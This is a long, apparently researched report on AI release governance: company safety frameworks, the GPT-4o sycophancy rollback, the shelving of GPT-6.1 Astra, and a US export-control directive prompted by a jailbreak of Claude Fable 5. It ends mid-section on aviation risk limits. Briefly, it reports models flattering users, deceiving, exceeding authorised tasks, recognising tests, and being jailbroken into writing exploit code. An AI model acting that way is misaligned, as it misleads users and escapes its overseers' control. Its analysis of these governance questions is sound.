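A company that builds a frontier model usually decides for itself whether the model is safe enough to release, whereas driverless taxis in California need permits from two state agencies. Federal officials did begin reviewing some models in 2026. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, twelve companies published frontier safety frameworks, which are their policies for making release decisions. The frameworks mainly address catastrophes, such as a biological attack planned with a model's help, rather than everyday errors.

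### From a test result to a release

Most frameworks rest on capability thresholds, but the companies differ in what a threshold calls for and in who decides.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4 (July 2026) | 2 (April 2025) | 3 (September 2025) |
| What a threshold calls for | Stronger protections, and a published analysis of the risk | Safeguards before release, and at the top level during development too | A safety case before general release |
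| Who advises | Internal experts, usually with some outside feedback | Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | Internal safety experts |
| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, which the board can overrule | A corporate governance body |

The Anthropic column comes from *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which the company still listed as current on 2 December. The other two columns describe the versions that Anterola, Ball and colleagues compared in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026).

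Suppose Anthropic's testers find that a new model could significantly help people with ordinary science degrees make a known biological weapon. That crosses the first of the four thresholds in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. The company must then maintain protections that include classifiers (software that detects and blocks dangerous requests), payments to outsiders who find ways around them, and security against theft of the model's weights. Internal experts assess the remaining risk, and colleagues criticise their draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is good enough and whether to release the model.

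Anthropic publishes a full Risk Report only every three to six months, so people may use a model for months before a report covers it. But when Anthropic releases a model that is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis at the same time.

The reports make an argument rather than compare a score with a pass mark. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case partly on the claim that expected harm from known misalignment (models pursuing goals their developer did not intend) is "low". It also lists weaknesses in the argument, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than the company believes.

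### Different companies, different thresholds

The same model can cross one company's threshold and not another's. OpenAI's "High" level for cyberattacks covers a model that can automate complete attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on whether the model would add expected harm "at severe scale". A model that could run such attacks but that few criminals were likely to get hold of might therefore reach only OpenAI's threshold.

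Anthropic has no threshold for cyber abilities in its policy. In the 2025 version, the company said that advanced hacking ability might pose serious risks but left the threshold undecided, and it dropped the category in the February 2026 rewrite. Anterola and colleagues note that the company still tests for these abilities. But without a threshold, the policy does not commit the company to any particular response to a worrying result.

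Anthropic's policy has a numerical threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The threshold is met if models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress doubles, with two years of progress made in one, for reasons that probably include automation. If more computing power and better methods make training 9 times as effective in a normal year, a year at double speed would make it 9 × 9 = 81 times as effective.

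In November 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that METR's researchers believed help from AI explained much of the increase. The increase alone does not meet the policy's threshold, because the policy compares progress with a period before AI contributed much to research. The Financial Times nevertheless reported that Anthropic had activated part of its policy, according to *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) on the Swedish technology site Techkoll.

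### What happens if a competitor goes first

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next capability level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) kept a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks acceptable. The 2026 version separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry. The company says it cannot promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally.

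Its reason is that a pause by one careful company could leave the least careful ones in the lead. The careful company would then lose influence and the chance to study the most advanced models. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen", but it wants to prepare for it. It promises to respond to competitors in three situations:

| Situation | Anthropic's promise |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a model that can automate AI research, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay development and release until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
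| Every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed their overall protection, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

People are most likely to worry about a situation between the first two, in which a reckless competitor is close behind. The policy says Anthropic would "strongly consider" a pause in other circumstances, but does not promise one.

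OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. Google DeepMind warns more generally in its framework that its measures will protect society only if other developers take similar ones.

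These provisions rely on marginal risk, the danger a company adds to what already exists. Suppose five companies sell models that can help with cyberattacks, and attackers who lose access to one use another. Withdrawing one model would prevent almost no attacks, so each company could honestly call its marginal risk small, even though withdrawing all five would prevent every attack that depended on them. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, warn that measuring risk against competitors could let the whole industry lower its standards.

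If marginal risk plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic requires both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust to approve the Risk Report. The trust's members have no financial stake in the company and choose some of its directors. The report must also compare competitors' safeguards and acknowledge significant risks in absolute terms. These requirements make it harder for the company to quietly use marginal risk to justify going ahead, although the people approving the report are still part of the company's own governance.

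### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and withdrew it within days because it flattered people. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had gone through the usual checks. Automated tests generally looked good, and users who were given the new version in A/B tests, which compare their reactions with those of other users, seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they had not specifically identified flattery, and OpenAI had no release test for it. The company released the update because of the favourable test results, despite the testers' concerns, and later described this as "the wrong call".

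OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and staff changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believed had weakened the main reward signal that limited flattery. People may give a thumbs-up to an answer that agrees with them even when it is bad for them. The A/B test had a similar weakness, because it measured whether people liked the new version.

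Such a test can also miss rare harm. If the update pushed one user in 10,000 towards a dangerous decision, a test on 5,000 people would more likely than not include none of them. At that rate, a full release to ChatGPT's roughly 500 million weekly users would affect about 50,000. Even if the test included one of them, that person might rate the conversation highly.

OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, explain updates better and let some users volunteer to try new versions early. These changes would have given the testers who had doubts a stronger case, but the company did not promise them a veto.

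### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

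User approval outweighed testers' doubts about GPT-4o, whereas poor alignment results were enough to stop the launch of Astra. OpenAI had promised in 2025 that such results could block a launch, but differences between the two cases could also explain the outcome. The doubts about GPT-4o were testers' impressions, while the evidence against Astra came from tests designed to find the problem. Deceiving people and exceeding instructions are also more dangerous in a model that can carry out long tasks by itself than in one that mostly chats.

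According to OpenAI, neither decision depended on a capability threshold. GPT-4o's flattery was unrelated to its skill at biology or hacking, and Astra's reported fault was how it used its abilities rather than how great they were. The company's other release checks therefore matter as much as its framework. To judge whether OpenAI stopped Astra at the right point, outsiders would need the test results and the limit the company applied.

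The delay was short, because OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. A company that can replace a failed model within weeks loses less by shelving it, and its competitors have less time to benefit from the gap. The decision to shelve a model would be harder if the fault took a year to fix.

### Anthropic's pause on general release

Anthropic announced a wider restriction on 30 November 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had paused general release of new frontier models so that safety measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause lasts until the classifiers that block misuse improve. Models already on sale remain available.

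The company also kept its own staff from fully using one frontier model pending more tests, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*. This matters because an unreleased model can still cause harm inside a company. For example, a misaligned model with access to research systems could interfere with the training of its successor.

Anthropic has also taken two measures that apply earlier in a model's development. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland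 (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that the training delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, because smaller-scale research continues. A 14-day wait for every model would do more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks.

The release pause is easier to justify than the training delay because its purpose is specific. If a classifier lets through one dangerous request in 100 and engineers reduce that to one in 1,000, each attempt becomes ten times less likely to succeed. Waiting for that improvement directly protects people attackers might harm. But Rojas's account doesn't include a score the classifiers must reach, so an outsider could not tell whether Anthropic ended the pause because the safeguards improved or because customers were impatient.

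Amodei said no incident had prompted the training delay. Anthropic's policy allows such caution but does not require it, so the company could release the next model without breaking a promise under the policy, provided it met the other terms.

### Who can edit the outside evaluators' reports

In September 2026, Amodei argued for bringing in outsiders because, although Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes that the law require frontier companies to admit embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access much like an employee's.

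Anthropic and OpenAI both announced arrangements of this kind that autumn, in *An update on independent evaluators*, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Much like an employee's | Within a scope agreed with each organisation |
| Redactions | The company can require narrow ones | The company can remove confidential information |
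| Publication | The company has no veto | Evaluators publish independently, but the company can request delays |

The power to delay a report can matter as much as the power to redact it. Suppose evaluators find in May that a model often deceives its testers, and the company plans to release it in June. Publishing the report in May could lead customers to wait or an executive to reconsider the release, whereas publishing it in August would mainly help people understand what had already gone wrong. Some delay is reasonable if a report describes an unfixed security hole, so a set limit on delays would help distinguish that case from an attempt to protect a launch.

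Anthropic has a separate procedure for outside review of its Risk Reports. It must commission a review if a report covers a model that can automate AI research and the public version omits information readers need to judge the risk. Reviewers see almost everything, may criticise the company's conduct, and must say whether the public redactions are reasonable. They cannot have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve each reviewer.

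Anthropic sends the report to outside reviewers within a week of sending it to the board and the trust, and asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved it. The company says it hopes to have outside reviews finished before the board sees the report, and may require this later. At present, a reviewer could find a serious mistake in the report after the release it was meant to justify.

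Outside evaluators can still produce evidence that a company might not publish. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled came from internal data and staff interviews, and it concerned a warning sign under Anthropic's own policy. But the arrangements only give evaluators access and let them express their views. They have no vote on release, so their influence depends on someone else responding to what they publish.

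### What the law adds

Three laws now refer to company frameworks. None sets a maximum probability of catastrophe that applies to every developer.

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. They can demonstrate compliance by signing a code of practice, published in July 2025, and giving the EU's AI Office a framework that meets the code's criteria. The code requires all signatories to examine the risks of loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Before releasing a model, a signatory must decide that the risks are acceptable and give the AI Office a report on the model. Each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, but must explain and justify them.

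California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and tell the state about critical safety incidents. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It does not specify how unlikely such an incident must be, so one company could accept a 1 in 1,000 chance and another only 1 in a million.

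A company that breaks its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million per violation. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. It is much easier to show that a developer broke a pledge to block 99.9 percent of dangerous requests than a pledge to use "appropriate" safeguards. Stelling and colleagues write that it is still unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also small for companies of this size. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026.

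New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, came closer to setting a common limit in its early form. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". It would have left a court or regulator, rather than the company, to decide what was unreasonable. The state then agreed to amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's.

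### How the frameworks scored

Laws that hold companies to their own frameworks are only as strong as the commitments in those frameworks. In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent.

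The researchers also calculated that a company would score 54 percent overall if it adopted the best practice in the twelve frameworks for each criterion.

| Area | Median | Best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks | 17% | 39% |

Companies could improve a lot by copying one another, especially in governance, where seven of the twelve scored zero on involving internal auditors. The highest scores for analysing risks were lower, which suggests that even the best frameworks offer little to copy in that area.

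Every company scored below 25 percent on defining its risk tolerance, the greatest risk it is willing to accept. A clear tolerance might be "no more than a 1 in 10,000 chance each year that our model helps cause an attack killing over 1,000 people". Most frameworks instead use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining how to measure them. As a result, a company can run hundreds of tests and report them all honestly without having stated what level of risk is too high.

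Such low scores warrant some caution. The researchers checked whether a framework contained a commitment, not how well the company carried it out, so a careful company with a vague document would score badly. They also acknowledge that scoring involved judgement. Nuclear power had decades of operating records from which to estimate the risk of accidents, and nobody has comparable data on AI-assisted pandemics. But a company can say how much risk it would accept without knowing the exact risk.

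Anthropic's score predates the February 2026 rewrite of its policy. The newer policy has more detail on outside review and on who must approve a risky decision, which could raise the score for governance. Its standard is still a "strong argument" that risk is low, rather than a stated probability, and Anthropic no longer promises to keep its own risk acceptable regardless of what competitors do.

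### Users and everyone else

Users influence release decisions mainly through the data companies collect from them. When OpenAI tested the GPT-4o update, users' ratings helped persuade the company to release it, but nobody asked them what kind of behaviour should block a launch. Volunteers for early testing can give more detailed feedback than a thumbs-up, but they are likely to be enthusiasts and may have little in common with, for example, a lonely teenager who talks to the model every night.

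People who do not use a model have even less influence, though the frameworks are largely meant to protect them. A hospital patient whose operation is cancelled after an AI-assisted cyberattack may never have used a chatbot. Anthropic seeks advice on its Risk Reports from "trusted external parties with relevant expertise", who are more likely to be biosecurity specialists than patients like this one. Researchers have also neglected the subject. Ziosi and colleagues include consultation among the usual parts of risk management, but leave it out of their review of open problems to keep the paper manageable.

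Consulting the public on every model would be slow, and sharing some test results could help an attacker. A company could more easily consult people about the limit on acceptable risk. It could ask a representative group how much risk of a serious attack would be worth faster medical research, then publish the group's answer beside its own. The group would not need to see dangerous details, and the company could reuse the limit for many releases.

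SB 53 gives outsiders a small role after release by requiring California to set up a way for the public to report critical safety incidents. Amodei would go further and let the government block a release that posed an unacceptable risk. Lifland thinks Amodei's proposals do not go far enough, but agrees with this one. He expects officials to face disputed judgements and "many huge problems", but prefers that to trusting companies to weigh the public's interests against their own.

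## US government review of frontier models in 2026

The US government used export-control law to force one of Anthropic's models off the market months before Amodei proposed giving the government legal power to block unsafe releases. It did so ten days after President Trump signed an executive order offering AI companies a voluntary review. Critics call the result "de facto licensing", meaning companies need the government's permission in practice even though no law requires it. The White House denies that it approves releases.

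### What the order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June 2026. The order gave agencies 60 days to set up the review, which covers only hacking ability. It would not cover a model that could help build a biological weapon but was poor at hacking.

Agencies had to develop a classified benchmark of "advanced cyber capabilities" and a threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and the defence of secret networks, makes that determination after consulting other officials. Under the voluntary framework, a developer can:

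- ask the government whether a model it is building is covered;
- give officials access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners";
- work with officials to choose those partners.

The 30 days end when the partners get access to the model, not at its public release. A company that gave officials access on 1 March could give partners access on 31 March, but the order sets no limit on how long the partners can have the model before the public does.

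If a new model can find a flaw in software that thousands of banks use, the banks need that head start to fix it before criminals get the same model. The order is meant to get covered models to organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities where appropriate. A delay could help them even if the model's safeguards were excellent.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But it does not forbid officials from restricting a model under other laws, and a later clause preserves the powers that agencies already have. Another clause says the order creates no right enforceable in court, so a company could not sue under the order if the review of its model took too long.

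### From 90 days to 30

An earlier draft would have given the government up to 90 days' access, according to SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Politico. The final version cut this to 30 days, which the law firm A&O Shearman considers the most significant change. NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, called the cut a "game changer" because companies could take part without delaying releases. Trump had reportedly scrapped a similar order 12 days earlier over fears that it would slow American companies in their race with China.

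Amodei says American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a 90-day review could have erased most of a company's lead. But under the shorter window, the government has only a third as much time to find and fix flaws.

### How Fable 5 left the market

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive security work. A source in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) said that Anthropic had told the government about the launch several times and that officials had not objected. The government had also helped test Fable's safeguards.

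On 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, warned officials about a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model to get around its safeguards). Amazon's researchers had used it to make Fable identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. At least five other companies also called officials that evening or the next morning.

On 12 June officials spent hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at Anthropic, the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down and offered no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from both models, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone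 that night.

The letter gave no specific details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Officials gave their reasons mostly through the press. One said Anthropic had refused to fix the vulnerabilities, and Sacks said Amodei had rejected requests to fix or halt the model, Digital Today reported. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company told only that it has 90 minutes to withdraw its main product is likely to refuse.

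### Was the jailbreak dangerous?

Anthropic argued that other companies' models could already do what Amazon had demonstrated. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models Anthropic tested could produce the same exploit code. One was Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, so barring foreigners from Fable did not keep this ability from them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with the findings.

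This evidence comes from Anthropic and an expert it chose, and it covers only what Amazon's researchers did. Officials could reasonably fear that a narrow bypass would lead to a broader one, which would have given access to Mythos's full abilities, though that fear applies to every model this capable. Anthropic had warned at launch that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, and it argued that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would halt almost all new releases. No company could meet a limit of zero jailbreaks, and no finite test could prove that a company had met it.

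### An export rule for a chatbot

Commerce relied on two provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department inform a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. Commerce regularly sends such notices, called "is-informed" letters, to companies that export chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security.

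A Harvard Law Review essay argues that the second provision fits poorly, because it concerns military-intelligence uses by certain countries, such as Russia and China, while the letter covered foreigners from all countries. The letter also did not specify which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. The essay adds that Anthropic might have had a defence under an exception for widely distributed software. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear. Anthropic complied with the letter and negotiated.

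Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). So there was no formal cross-check that might have caught a mistake before the government removed a product that, according to Anthropic, hundreds of millions of people could use.

### The conditions of return

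On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic "no longer required" a licence to export Mythos 5 or Claude Fable 5, as reported in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 became available to the public again on 1 July.

Before that, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The company says it blocks the technique in more than 99 percent of cases. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards, and Anthropic reports that they found both extraordinarily strong.

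Neither side presented the 99 percent figure as a pass mark, and it applies to only one technique. If each attempt had an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63 percent chance of at least one success. Anthropic says that whatever gets through is too vague to help an attacker. The new classifier also affects ordinary programmers, because it blocks more harmless coding requests, which then go to an older model.

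Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, staff and computing power for joint research, and help in developing a common industry standard. The company describes these commitments as a mix of existing work and its own new proposals. Outsiders cannot tell whether the government would have lifted the controls without them.

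Some earlier users of Mythos did not regain access to it. ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported on 1 July that only American organisations with government approval could use the model. The legal requirement for a licence had ended by then, but Anthropic was still coordinating with officials on who else could have it.

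### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The government intervened earlier with OpenAI's next model, GPT-5.6. Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked the company to limit the model to a few partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source said officials acted because the model had "Mythos-like" ability. Lutnick wanted to be sure all relevant parts of government had tested and approved the model.

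Accounts differ on whether officials had to approve each customer or were only told who the customers were. The original evidence is a memo to staff, obtained by The Information, in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that during the preview officials would be "approving access customer by customer". OpenAI's public wording was weaker. Its *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes a small group of partners "whose participation has been shared with the government".

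OpenAI began a preview of GPT-5.6 on 26 June with about 20 vetted partners (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout*). CAISI tested the model while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions, and OpenAI released it broadly on 9 July. When Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the administration had given a "green light", a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted." The official said that companies decide the timing and scope of their releases, and that the June order bars mandatory licensing.

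The memo is the best evidence of how OpenAI understood the preview, because Altman was telling his own staff what to expect. None of these accounts mentions officials turning down a customer, which would be clearer proof of a veto. The White House is right that no law required OpenAI to get permission, but its denial overstates the order, which only declines to authorise licensing. The denial also leaves out that OpenAI had just seen Anthropic refuse a request to withdraw a model and receive a binding directive the same day.

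### A framework nobody outside can read

Officials finished the framework by its 1 August deadline and invited companies to discuss it at the White House three days later. The official who confirmed this gave no details of the contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The White House also would not say who had seen the framework or when companies would start using it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

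In September a coalition of groups from the left and right called for the framework's publication. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that open-source developers had been largely left out of the preview. A large company with a copy can plan its launch around the rules, while a small developer about to publish a model's weights may not know whether the rules cover it. The developer also could not withdraw the weights after release the way Anthropic withdrew Fable.

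The framework was still secret in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders did not know, among other things, which models it covers. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it.

### Does the word "licensing" fit?

| | Executive order | Fable 5 directive | GPT-5.6 preview |
|---|---|---|---|
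| Who decides | NSA director decides which models are covered | Commerce Department | OpenAI, at the White House's request |
| Published limit | None, because the threshold is classified | None | None |
| Deadline | Up to 30 days' access before partners get the model | None announced; lifted after 18 days | None announced; ended after 13 days |
| Reasons | Officials share assessments with developers "as appropriate" | No specific details in the letter | General security concerns |
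| Appeal | No enforceable rights | No special process; Anthropic negotiated | None, since it was formally a request |
| Role for the public | None | None | None |

For 18 days Fable was literally subject to licensing, because Anthropic needed an export licence to let any foreigner use it. "De facto licensing" is a fair description of the government's request on GPT-5.6, because OpenAI had good reason to think it could not refuse. An administration official had told Axios in June that any model at Mythos's level or above would need to go through the administration. It is harder to say whether the description still fits in December, because the current rules are secret.

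Normal licensing gives applicants more protection than the US review of frontier models does. A company that seeks FDA authorisation for an eye-screening tool can find out which route applies and what it must show. A chatbot developer in China can read the pass marks. In the US frontier model review, a classified threshold determines which models officials review, but the order sets no standard for safeguards that officials could use to decide when a model is ready for release.

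It is also unclear who makes the decisions in this process. The order gives the NSA director the central role and the Commerce Department only a consultative one. Yet Commerce issued the June directive, and its secretary and testing centre were prominent in the release of GPT-5.6.

### The case for secrecy and speed

Officials fear that advanced models will find software flaws that foreign militaries and intelligence services can exploit, according to DW. A detailed public benchmark could show those services which attacks worry the government most. It could also help a developer train a model to score just below the threshold, much as a company can train a model to answer China's published questions.

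Speed matters because a password database could be stolen or a power grid disabled before a hearing is held. Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* presents the case for stopping access first and settling the technical argument later, and finds it persuasive. Regulators in other fields also act first, as when California ordered Waymo off its freeways over an "imminent hazard".

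These arguments justify keeping the test questions secret and acting within hours in an emergency, but they are much weaker reasons for hiding the rest of the process. Without revealing any software flaws, the government could publish who makes the decision, how long it may take and how a company can challenge it. It could also give a company written reasons within a week of an emergency order, and let people with security clearances hear an appeal.

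Secrecy also makes the threshold easy to change. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the government may be able to expand or narrow the review without public notice or consultation. If officials lowered the threshold, outsiders couldn't tell whether they did so because models had become more dangerous or because they disliked a particular company.

### No licences, or licences in law

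Opponents of licensing see the events of June as proof that informal vetting becomes compulsory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order was always a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime", and that the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 confirmed it. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that export controls make little sense for a cloud service, because users can hide their location and an American could forward the model's answers to someone abroad.

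Delaying a release for review can also harm the people the review is meant to protect. OpenAI complained that the preview kept its best tools from cyber defenders, among others. A hospital security team that was not among the 20 or so partners had to wait 13 days for a model that might have found a security flaw in its network. The wait was short, and attackers had to wait too, but the harm would grow with every model and every week of review.

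Anthropic wants the opposite remedy. On the day it lost Fable, it repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Its position is partly self-interested, because a large company can afford the lawyers and testers that a licensing law would require. But a statute would also bind the government, and Anthropic would have benefited from one that required officials to state their evidence and compare Fable with models already on sale.

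Both camps object to a power without published rules, but they disagree about whether Congress should write the rules or remove the power. Abolishing the voluntary framework alone would not remove the power, because the June directive rested on export-control law.

### Plans for the new Congress

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and take control in January 2027. In *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, the law firm WilmerHale (2026) expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Committees could demand the framework and question the officials who wrote it, in closed session when the material is classified. They could also ask how many models the government has reviewed, how long each review took and whether officials rejected any customers.

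According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the election made strong AI legislation much more likely, but any bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto. To sign one, Trump would have to accept limits on a process that his administration now runs as it chooses.

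## Numerical risk limits compared with management standards

If Congress passes a licensing law for AI models, someone will have to decide how safe a model must be. For nuclear reactors, Congress left that decision to the regulator. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 called for "adequate protection" of public health and safety but did not define the term, and for three decades US regulators licensed reactors without an official figure for acceptable risk.

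### Nuclear safety goals

Until 1975, regulators had no method for calculating the chance of a serious reactor accident, according to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a 2025 history from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Engineers instead imagined severe accidents and made cautious assumptions about the consequences. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the agency's advisory committee recommended numerical goals. The NRC held two workshops with industry, universities and public interest groups, published a draft for comment, and tested the goals for two years without using them in licensing.

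The final policy, issued in 1986, contains two numerical objectives:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of death from all other accidents.
- For people within 10 miles, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the cancer risk from all other causes.

If other accidents kill 50 in every 100,000 people a year, reactor accidents should kill no more than one in 2 million of the plant's closest neighbours a year. Nobody could check whether a plant meets this limit by counting deaths, so the NRC also uses benchmarks for earlier stages of an accident. Severe damage to the reactor core should happen less than once in 10,000 years of operation, and a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years. Engineers can estimate these frequencies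 by analysing the parts of the plant. If the core is damaged once in 10,000 years and the containment fails in one of every 100 such accidents, a large release happens once in a million years.

Even a simple percentage depends on choices about what to count. The trial version of the cancer objective averaged the risk over everyone within 50 miles. Most of the radiation would fall much closer to the plant, so a reactor could have met that limit but exceeded it if the risk had been averaged only over people within 10 miles.

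The Commission also excluded sabotage from the goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk, and promised to keep that risk very low by other means. Its advisers wanted an objective for how well a plant's staff run it, but the Commission treated this as a major uncertainty instead. The policy states that the goals are not meant to be the "sole basis for licensing decisions". In 1990 the Commission added that risk calculations were still too uncertain to serve as licensing requirements. It used the goals mainly to judge whether its regulations as a whole were strict enough. *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement* (Travers, 2001) confirms that the policy was never a regulation, though it shaped the guidelines the NRC uses when it considers requiring improvements to existing plants.

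### One in a billion flight hours

Aircraft designers work to a limit that looks stricter, which was derived from accident records and some round figures. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators attributed 10 percent of accidents to aircraft systems, or about four per 10 million flight hours, and set a goal of less than one per 10 million. They assumed that a large aircraft has about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so they limited each failure to one in a billion flight hours. An aircraft with 300 such possible failures, all at the limit, would crash three times as often as the goal allows.

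The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) sets the allowance according to how bad the failure would be:

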